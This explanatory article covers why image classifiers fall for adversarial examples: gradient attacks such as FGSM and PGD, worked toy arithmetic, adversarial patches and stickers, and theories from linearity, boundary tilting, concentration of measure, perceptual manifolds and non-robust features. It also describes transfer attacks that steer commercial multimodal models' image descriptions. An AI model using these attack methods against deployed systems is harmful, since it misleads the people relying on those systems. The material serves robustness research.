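# Why image classifiers are fooled by adversarial examples more easily than people, and whether generative feedback could help

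## What adversarial examples are and how they are found

An image classifier is a computer program that labels what a picture shows, such as "panda" or "stop sign". Most modern classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled pictures. An adversarial example is a picture altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label while a person still sees the original object. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named these pictures in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) credits both their work and work by Biggio and colleagues from 2013.

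The weakness has persisted through several generations of models. In one example from *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all describe an altered picture of a panda as a dog. People rarely make such mistakes, and researchers have long asked why. One proposed remedy is to have a network check what it recognizes against knowledge of how such objects look, as people are thought to do.

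### From pixels to class scores

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Many programs divide these numbers by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1. The images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels and so contain 3,072 numbers. A 224 by 224 image contains 150,528.

The network passes these numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, commonly replacing negative sums with zero. The last layer produces one score z for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

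p(c | x) = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here x is the image and c is a class. During training, the computer measures the error on each labelled image with a loss L, typically −log p(y | x), where y is the correct label. The loss is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The computer then calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and adjusts each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

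The same calculation can continue back to the image's colour values and give the gradient of the loss with respect to them, written ∇ₓL. Each entry in this gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as one colour value rises. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes each colour value in the direction that raises the loss.

### The definition and its budgets

Take a classifier f and an image x that it correctly labels y. Following Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a changed image x′ = x + δ is an adversarial example if

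f(x′) ≠ y, ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, and the true label of x′ is still y.

The change δ is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. In a targeted attack, the classifier must also output a specific wrong label that the attacker has picked. The condition about the true label is needed because an attacker with a large enough budget can erase the object. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that anyone allowed to move every value by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Researchers have no formula for checking the true label, so they choose ε small enough that the label should not change.

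The size of δ depends on how one measures it, and two measures dominate:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single value: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length of the whole change: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²).

An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value at once by up to 8 of its 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range, so a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce and colleagues use this budget for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their L2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, which allows a change of a little over 2 steps if all 3,072 values change equally, or about 127 steps if only one value changes.

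Both measures only roughly approximate what people notice. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can produce a large L2 change that hardly anyone would see. Croce and colleagues therefore call robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

### Following the gradient

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network output a chosen label while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they used a standard numerical optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the change's size and the loss for the chosen label. They used this method to turn a random selection of photographs into pictures that AlexNet, then a leading classifier, labelled "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 steps out of 255.

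That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function reduces each entry in the gradient to +1 or −1, so every value moves by the full budget. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other change within the L∞ budget would raise it further. For an L2 budget, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes a variant that divides the gradient by its L2 length instead of taking signs. Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, to change the label that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they used a much larger budget of 0.25, and one network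 misread 89.4% of the digits with an average confidence of 97.6%.

A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a grey image has three pixels with values (100, 150, 200), and a classifier separates cats from dogs with the score

s = 0.02x₁ − 0.03x₂ + 0.01x₃ + 0.7, where p(cat) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

For this image, s = 0.2 and p(cat) = 0.55, so the classifier correctly outputs "cat". The gradient of the loss is (−0.0090, +0.0135, −0.0045), so darkening the first and third pixels or brightening the second raises the loss. With a budget of 8 brightness steps per pixel, the fast gradient sign method changes the image to (92, 158, 192). The score s drops to −0.28, p(cat) falls to 0.43, and the label changes to "dog".

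Real networks bend, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop doing so a short distance away. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x_t, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Mądry and colleagues start the search at a random point inside the budget. In the toy case, suppose that point is (105, 143, 193) and α is 2. One step gives (103, 145, 191). The third pixel is now 9 below its original value of 200, which is over budget, so the projection resets it to 192 and the image becomes (103, 145, 192). The probability of "cat" is now 0.58, down from 0.61. The label changes on the fifth step, and by the eighth the image has reached (92, 158, 192), the same result the one-step method gave.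 The two methods agree here only because the toy classifier is linear and its gradient never changes sign.

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues took 7 or 20 steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. To test whether the search tends to get stuck in poor spots, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points for each of five test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better, though it cannot rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss that following the gradient never reaches.

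### Fooling images and patches

Two other kinds of image are also often called adversarial examples. One is the "fooling image", which looks like nothing recognisable but still receives a confident label. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) made these with an evolutionary algorithm that started with random images, mutated them, and kept any mutant that scored higher for some class than every earlier image. Images evolved pixel by pixel resembled television static, while those produced by small pattern-generating networks had stripes and repeated shapes. After 5,000 generations, AlexNet's median confidence in the patterned images was 88% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and some scored above 99.99%. Random noise can fool a classifier even without evolution. Goodfellow and colleagues fed it to a digit classifier, which assigned a digit with more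 than 50% probability to 98% of the samples. Fooling images fall outside the definition above because they have no original object or true label to preserve.

A patch, by contrast, sits in a real scene in full view. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the limit on how far a pixel may change and confined the change to one small region. They optimised the patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations so that it would work almost anywhere, then printed it as a sticker. A classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but when the sticker was placed beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), black and white stickers on a stop sign caused a road-sign classifier to mislabel it in every laboratory image and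 in 84.8% of video frames from a moving vehicle. However, according to *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019), a later test found that the same stickers did not fool state-of-the-art detectors, which locate objects in a whole scene.

Patches matter for security, but they pose less of a puzzle about vision. Anyone can see the sticker, and Brown and colleagues suggest that it works because it is more conspicuous to the network than any real object and the task allows only one label per picture. A perturbation that changes each pixel by a few steps has no such obvious explanation.

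### White-box attacks, robust accuracy and transfer

The gradient methods above are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. These attacks are the hardest test for a classifier, and the usual measure of success, robust accuracy, is based on them. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and count the images still classified correctly. A published figure is therefore an upper bound that a better attack may lower.

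Strong attacks can lower a classifier's accuracy much more than weak ones. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on attacked images to make it harder to fool. It scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the one-step method and 45.8% against 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Ordinary training gave no protection to a standard CIFAR-10 classifier listed by Croce and colleagues, which scored 94.78% on clean images and 0.00% on images attacked with an L2 budget of 0.5.

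An attacker without access to a model's weights can still build adversarial examples on a different model, called the surrogate, and try them on the target. Examples that also fool the target are said to transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared many methods at a budget of 16/255, building every example on ResNet-50. The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each model misclassified. VGG-16 is an older network broadly similar in design to ResNet-50, while ViT, a vision transformer, has a quite different design.

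| Attack built on ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| Fast gradient sign, ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| GRA, a method designed for transfer | 97.5% | 84.6% | 46.3% |

Repeating the basic step makes the attack nearly perfect on the surrogate but less effective on other networks, presumably because the extra steps fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate. Methods designed for transfer recover much of the loss, and they now work on large commercial models too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built examples on openly available image encoders and used them to steer six commercial models' descriptions towards a chosen target picture. On average, this succeeded in 47.7% of cases with perturbations of up to 8/255, and 81.4% with up to 16/255.

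How well adversarial examples transfer also depends on the kind of network they were built on. Croce and colleagues found that examples built on ordinary networks transfer well to other ordinary networks and to robust classifiers, which are made less sensitive to small perturbations. They found that examples built on robust classifiers transfer poorly to ordinary networks.

### Feedback connections and generative models

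Nearly all the classifiers mentioned so far are feedforward networks, in which signals pass through each layer once on their way from the pixels to the class scores. A recurrent network contains loops, so activity at one moment affects the same units a moment later, and the network needs several rounds of processing to settle on an answer. Feedback connections create loops by running from a higher layer back to a lower one. They allow a first guess at the object to change how the network processes edges and textures. In generative feedback, these connections carry a prediction of the lower layer's activity or of the image itself.

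A separate distinction concerns what the model learns. A discriminative classifier learns p(y | x), the probability of each label given the image, and nothing about which images are likely to occur. A generative classifier learns p(x | y), how probable this particular image is among pictures of each class, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) p(k)

The sum in the denominator is p(x), the overall probability of the image. A discriminative model divides the space of possible images among its classes, including vast regions that contain no natural pictures, and it can assign very high confidence to images deep inside those regions. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that also computed p(x) could discount its confidence when an image was improbable. They could not test this on ImageNet because no generative model could handle that dataset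 in 2014.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested a generative model, a type of deep Boltzmann machine, that classified MNIST digits. It misclassified 0.88% of clean images and 97.5% of adversarial ones at a budget of 0.25. One early model tested on simple digits can't settle whether generative models are more robust, but the result shows that a generative model can fail as badly as a discriminative one.

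### What an explanation has to account for

Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every image they tried on every network they studied, including linear classifiers with no hidden layers. More than a decade of work on defences has not eliminated the problem. *Position* (2025), a critical assessment of the field, describes robustness to small bounded perturbations as still largely unsolved.

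The perturbations usually look like static when magnified, but random static of the same size has very little effect. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still got 51% right. Perturbations found by their search were about one-sixteenth as strong and reduced accuracy to zero. The perturbations therefore have structure, even if people cannot easily see it. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that change a network's label for most natural images. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) found that averaging the perturbations from many networks can reveal recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog.

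Adversarial examples built for one network can also fool another. This transfer is harder to explain than the existence of adversarial examples, since a flaw peculiar to one network should not affect others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) treats existence and transfer as separate questions that a good theory should answer together. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations built on the first network raised the second one's error to only 5.9%, but when they enlarged the same perturbations by more than half, the error reached 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of equal strength. Different models also tend to make the same mistake. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread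 a digit, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

People looking at these pictures nearly always still name the original object. Experiments have since found that people are not completely immune, but they are far more accurate than an ordinary classifier at perturbation sizes that reduce the classifier's accuracy to zero.

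## Linear responses and the geometry of high-dimensional images

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the real numbers. A test image would almost never land in a pocket, but every image would have one nearby. This guess didn't explain why training should produce such pockets, or why two networks should have them in the same places. Goodfellow and colleagues instead proposed that networks respond too linearly to their inputs, and that an image has so many pixels that tiny changes add up.

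### How small changes add up

Consider a linear classifier with the score s = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each colour value in the image. A perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ = Σ wᵢδᵢ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every value by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign:

largest shift = ε Σ|wᵢ| = ε · m · n

Here m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of colour values. The budget ε stays the same however large the image is, but the shift grows with n.

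A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. Each value then contributes 0.000314 to the shift, and the two kinds of perturbation compare as follows:

- Aligned with the weights: 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96.
- Random signs: √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel.

The aligned perturbation is about 55 times as effective, although both change every value by the same amount. If the score starts at 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.62 for "cat", the aligned perturbation lowers the probability to 0.39 and flips the label. The random perturbation typically changes the probability by less than half a percentage point. For a 224 by 224 image, the ratio rises to about 388. Fawzi and Fawzi (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that robustness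 to random noise and robustness to adversarial perturbations differ in this way in high-dimensional problems.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected the same arithmetic to apply. They changed an image of a handwritten digit step by step in the direction given by the gradient's signs and plotted the network's ten class scores. The scores followed nearly straight lines, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε, so the adversarial examples filled a broad region rather than a small pocket. By the same arithmetic, training on random noise should help very little. A network trained on images with random changes of ±ε still misread 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% without the added noise.

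The linear account also explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. A perturbation only has to point in roughly the same direction as a network's gradient, and networks trained on the same task tend to learn similar weights. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a less linear model, a radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only to images close to a stored template. It still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They could not extend this resistance to deeper models, because every version non-linear enough to resist the attack fitted its training data badly.

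### Objections to the linear account

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the ordinary score w·x also grows with the number of pixels. If the score and the change a perturbation makes to it grow at the same rate, a larger image is no easier to attack. They tested this by enlarging MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels and training a linear classifier on each version. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool them looked equally strong, even though the larger images had about 50 times as many pixels.

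How far this objection applies depends on what the extra pixels contain. Enlarging a digit adds pixels that repeat their neighbours, so the ordinary score grows as fast as the attacker's shift. If every pixel varied independently, the variation in the ordinary score would grow only in proportion to √n, more slowly than the attacker's shift. Photographs fall between these cases, so pixel count alone cannot predict how vulnerable a classifier will be.

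Tanay and Griffin also built a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Each image had 10,000 pixels, with random noise in the left half and either solid black or solid white in the right half. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted the right half evenly. Following its gradient turned a black half grey and then white, so the label changed only when the image itself had changed class. On MNIST, the perturbations that fool linear classifiers are plainly visible and resemble an average 3 with an average 7 subtracted, while those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are faint, fine-grained static. Linearity therefore does not explain why much smaller perturbations fool deep networks.

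*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the hypothesis more directly. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their response is exactly linear within each of many small regions and bends at the borders. The paper examined the straight line from an image to its fast-gradient-sign version and found that the two ends lay in different linear regions. The response also bent more often along this line than along random ones. This rules out the strict form of the hypothesis, in which the image and its adversarial version share one linear region. A looser form could still hold, because a response with many slight bends can be nearly linear overall. Attacks that take repeated small steps work better than those that take a single large one, which is further evidence that the bends matter.

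The arithmetic holds for any network if the change to the image is small enough, but it doesn't explain why training would produce large gradients in directions along which natural images hardly vary.

### Boundaries that lean towards the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation gives such a reason. Suppose that an image consists of only two numbers. The first, x₁, is −1 for one class and +1 for the other. The second, x₂, stays within about 0.001 of zero for both. The obvious boundary is x₁ = 0, which lies a distance of 1 from the centre of each class. But the boundary x₁ + 60x₂ = 0 sorts the data equally well, because 60x₂ is at most about 0.06, too little to change the sign of the sum. This boundary passes within 0.017 of each class centre, so an attacker can cross it with a tiny change. Almost all of that change is in x₂, which moves outside the range found in natural images.

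They call this boundary tilting. The boundary leans along a direction in which the data vary little, so the problem doesn't show up on the training images. In one calculation, the variance in the tilted direction was a millionth of the variance in the main one, and tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees changed the label of only 0.2% of the data. Photographs have many directions of low variance because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, which fits the static-like look of the perturbations. Random noise seldom pushes an image across the tilted boundary because, in a space of many dimensions, it rarely points in the right direction.

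In linear classifiers, the tilt depended on regularisation, a penalty that discourages large weights. A strong penalty kept the boundary midway between the class averages, while a weak one let it tilt to fit chance patterns in the training set. Tanay and Griffin concluded that proper regularisation could prevent the strongest adversarial examples. This approach has not worked well in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues found that common regularisation methods did little to reduce vulnerability, and that even a small penalty on the first layer's weights left one network with more than 5% error on its training data.

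Training on attacked images works better, and *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that this is because it removes the tilt. Perturbed images made to attack networks trained this way stay closer to the set of natural images, which supports the conjecture. However, the mathematics of tilting covers only two-class linear classifiers, so the explanation is plausible but unproven for deep networks.

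### Theorems about every possible classifier

The linearity and tilting explanations both place the cause in the classifier. In 2018 several groups asked whether the geometry of the images might make adversarial examples unavoidable for any classifier. Their proofs rest on concentration of measure, which means that in high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that is not too small.

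If the southern hemisphere of a globe is extended north of the equator by a strip 0.1 radians wide, or about 6 degrees of latitude, the enlarged region covers 55% of the globe. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the region enlarged in the same way covers all but about one part in 70 million. If the southern hemisphere holds the images that a classifier labels "dog", nearly every "cat" image on the sphere is therefore within 0.1 radians of the dog region. Giving the dog region a different shape of the same size wouldn't reduce the number of images this close to it, because a hemisphere already has the fewest of any region that covers half the sphere.

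In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lay on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. But an attack that moved only along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

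They proved that if a classifier is correct on a fraction p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For 99% accuracy in 500 dimensions, this bound is about 0.1. The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, but on this task a classifier can avoid them. A simpler network whose form suited the problem learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data and had no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, the same network did have adversarial examples.

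Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, moved the argument to the cube of all images with values between 0 and 1. Take a class whose label the classifier gives to at most half of the cube. They proved that a random image from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with probability at least

1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

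U is the highest probability density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. It equals 1 if the class is spread evenly over all possible images and grows as the class becomes more concentrated. With U = 1 and the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of ε = 0.5, the formula implies that at least 93% of the images are vulnerable. The guarantee is much weaker for L∞ perturbations. At ε = 8/255, the same formula gives a negative lower bound, which guarantees nothing.

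*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) starts from a different assumption, that a smooth function turns a list of d random numbers into a natural image, as many image generators do. Smooth means that the image changes by at most L times as much as the numbers do. If no class holds more than half of the images, a perturbation of length 2L fools any classifier on more than 80% of them. A typical image has a length of about √d on the same scale, so the perturbation is relatively tiny when d is large. The proof also covers transfer, showing that two accurate classifiers must share many of their adversarial perturbations.

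### Whether photographs meet the premises

The theorems apply to any classifier, including a person naming the object in a picture. People do make errors, since the human labels for CIFAR-10 used in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) show them disagreeing about some of the images. If photographs filled image space as evenly as points fill a sphere, even a small error rate would put an image that people misclassify within a few brightness steps of nearly every picture. People seem to have no such weakness. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if human vision resists small perturbations, no smooth generator with a very high-dimensional input can describe natural images.

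Under the theorems, bad perturbations exist, but nobody can compute a person's gradients to look for them. This leaves a gap in the argument, because people's resistance to perturbations built for networks is weaker evidence than resistance to a white-box attack on the brain would be. However, measurements on the images themselves support the same conclusion.

Photographs are far from evenly spread, and the cube theorem is very sensitive to this. If a class merely confined each of its 3,072 colour values to half the available range, U would be 2 to the power of 3,072, and the formula would give no guarantee for perturbations shorter than about 18, or 36 times the usual L2 budget. Shafahi and colleagues concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions. They replaced every MNIST pixel with a block of identical pixels and proved that the limits on robustness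 grow in exact proportion to the image's size. They also found that networks were far more vulnerable on CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions) than on enlarged MNIST digits (3,136 dimensions). CIFAR-10 images vary in more complicated ways.

Real networks also perform far below the theoretical limits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed an artificial set of errors that contained 1% of MNIST digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An ordinary network's errors covered fewer digits, 0.7%, but lay at an average distance of only 1.3. When they drew a boundary across a direction of very low variance, an extreme form of boundary tilting, the errors covered just 0.01% of the digits but lay at an average distance of 0.084. For CIFAR-10, Fawzi and colleagues calculated that perturbations a tenth as long as the image would fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A standard network failed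 at a five-hundredth of that length, and one trained on attacked images failed at a fiftieth.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated the limit that concentration places on robustness for CIFAR-10, without assuming a formula for the distribution of images. Mahloujifar and colleagues covered dense clusters of images with high-dimensional boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as a hypothetical classifier's mistakes, and counted the images in that region or within 8/255 of it. The region itself contained 14.22% of the test images, and the count including nearby images was 29.21%. The network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on attacked images misclassified fewer clean images, 12.70%, but 52.96% under attack. Mahloujifar and colleagues inferred that concentration could not be the only cause of this vulnerability. Their method shows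 that a classifier could make a similar number of mistakes on clean images and far fewer under attack, but not that any network can learn to do so.

Later theoretical work mostly supports this view. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier exists when most images of each class fall within their own set and these sets are far enough apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, concludes that the sphere theorem probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

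High-dimensional geometry may still matter inside the network. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that even untrained networks with random weights have adversarial examples. The proof applies a concentration result to the set of rotations in high-dimensional space.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that researchers had measured the wrong dimension. What matters, in their account, is how much of image space a network assigns to each class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as every possible image to which the network gives that class with more than 90% confidence:

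PM = { x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

To sample it, they start with an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class's probability. After each step they reset any colour value that has left the range from 0 to 1, and they stop once the confidence passes 90%. Repeating this from new noise yields up to a million samples per class.

Their main measure of dimension is the participation ratio. If λⱼ is the variance of the samples along their j-th principal direction, then

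dimension = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

A set of samples that varies equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others scores 20. If one direction dominates, the score is close to 1. A second measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, but it underestimates the dimension when it is high, unless the number of samples is enormous.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the natural images in a class. The second measure gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies as cats exponentially many images that a person would not.

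The results were similar for larger images. A standard ImageNet network had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of one class. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, had a ratio above 135,000. Its ratio was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters, and both sets of samples looked like noise.

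To connect dimension with vulnerability, they replaced the perceptual manifold with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point in the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random colour values has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point lies about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid reaches out by about R to meet it. In their simulation with D = 3,072, the squared distance fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

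This led to two predictions, which they tested on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from Croce and colleagues' public ranking. As predicted, networks with higher robust accuracy had perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the manifold also rose as dimension fell, from near zero for the highest-dimensional manifolds to about 600 for the lowest. Searches that started from natural images gave slightly shorter distances in the same order, and a smaller set of ImageNet networks showed both trends.

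Even the most robust networks had participation ratios of about 250, far above the 10 of natural images. One of them classified 71.07% of images correctly under attack, roughly the level that Mahloujifar and colleagues estimated in 2019 to be possible. Its lowest-dimensional classes were deer, dog and horse, with ratios between 80 and 140, and the samples for these classes were recognisable as animals. Most other samples, from this network and the others, looked like noise.

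### Does high dimension cause the weakness?

The correlation is strong, but a common cause could produce it. The robust networks on such rankings owe most of their robustness to adversarial training, which means training on attacked images with their correct labels. This directly penalizes a network for placing a wrong class near a training image. It could make the perceptual manifolds less spread out as a side effect, even if their lower dimension contributes nothing to robustness. The trend also has exceptions, such as a network with a robust accuracy of 43.21% whose participation ratio for frogs was 3,016, barely below that of a network with no robustness.

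The sampling method may produce part of this result. Any region defined by a confidence above 90% has some thickness in every direction, so in every network it strictly has all 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread, and every sample starts as random noise. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063. In a standard network, the search reaches 90% confidence almost at once, so the samples stay nearly as varied as the noise they started from. In a robust network, the search travels further and has more opportunity to give the samples a common pattern. Distance and measured dimension would then be linked even if dimension had no effect on robustness. The samples show that noise-like images fill much of a standard network's "cat" region, but they are less reliable as a measure of the region's shape.

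The ellipsoid calculation supports the direction of the effect but not its size. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while changing every colour value by 8/255 moves an image by only about 1.7. An attacker limited to changes of that size usually could not reach even the full-dimensional ellipsoid. The calculation also places the ellipsoid at random, whereas training puts each class region in a particular position relative to the photographs.

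The comparison with people is also uneven. Salvatore and colleagues searched all possible images to get the networks' figure, but used only photographs of the class for people. Photographs are a small part of what a person would confidently call a cat, which also includes drawings, cartoons, and pictures with odd colours or covered in static. Adding these would raise the human figure above 10 by an unknown amount, though it would probably remain far below 3,060, since nobody sees a cat in pure noise.

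To test whether the dimension of perceptual manifolds affects a network's vulnerability or only reflects it, researchers could train a network to have low-dimensional manifolds without showing it any attacked images, and then attack it. None of the 18 networks had been trained to have low-dimensional manifolds. If a network trained this way resisted attack, the case for dimension as a cause would be much stronger.

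## Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

In Tanay and Griffin's example, the boundary leaned along x₂, a direction that carried no information about the class. Suppose instead that x₂ is always +0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the other. It now predicts the label perfectly, but nobody would notice it, and an attacker can reverse it with a change of 0.002. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that photographs contain many such patterns, that networks learn them because they help to classify new images, and that attacks succeed by reversing them.

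### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A measure of how furry an image looks would count, and so would a weighted sum of its pixels. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and with E standing for the average over all images, they distinguish:

- **Useful feature:** E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0, so the feature tends to have the same sign as the label.
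- **Robustly useful feature:** E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0, so the feature still tends to match the label after the worst perturbation δ within the budget.
- **Useful, non-robust feature:** the first average is positive, but the attacker can make the second one negative.

In the example above, the rescaled feature is 1,000x₂, which equals y, so the first average is 1. With a budget of 0.002 per value, the second average is −1. For the visible feature x₁, which equals −1 or +1, the first average is also 1, but the second falls only to 0.998.

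Ordinary training has no term that favours x₁ over x₂. In the simplest version that Ilyas and colleagues consider, the classifier computes a weighted sum of features, and training minimises

−E[ y · (b + Σ w_f f(x)) ]

Each feature lowers this loss in proportion to its usefulness, regardless of its robustness. Ordinary training therefore doesn't favor a tail or a pair of ears over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) goes further and proves that, for a two-layer network on artificial data with both robust and non-robust features, ordinary training mainly learns the non-robust ones. Adversarial training instead raises the loss when a network relies on a feature that a small change to the image can reverse.

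### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the weakness, a network trained without them should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. They first made a robust classifier by adversarial training. For each training image x, they took an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 gradient steps, until it produced nearly the same activity as x in the robust classifier's last hidden layer. They gave the resulting image x's label. Because they chose the starting image without regard to that label, only features the robust classifier used should still predict it.

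They trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the ordinary way, with no attacks during training. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard classifier in place of the robust one.

| Training | Clean images | Attacked, L2 budget 0.25 | Attacked, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
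| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust classifier | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
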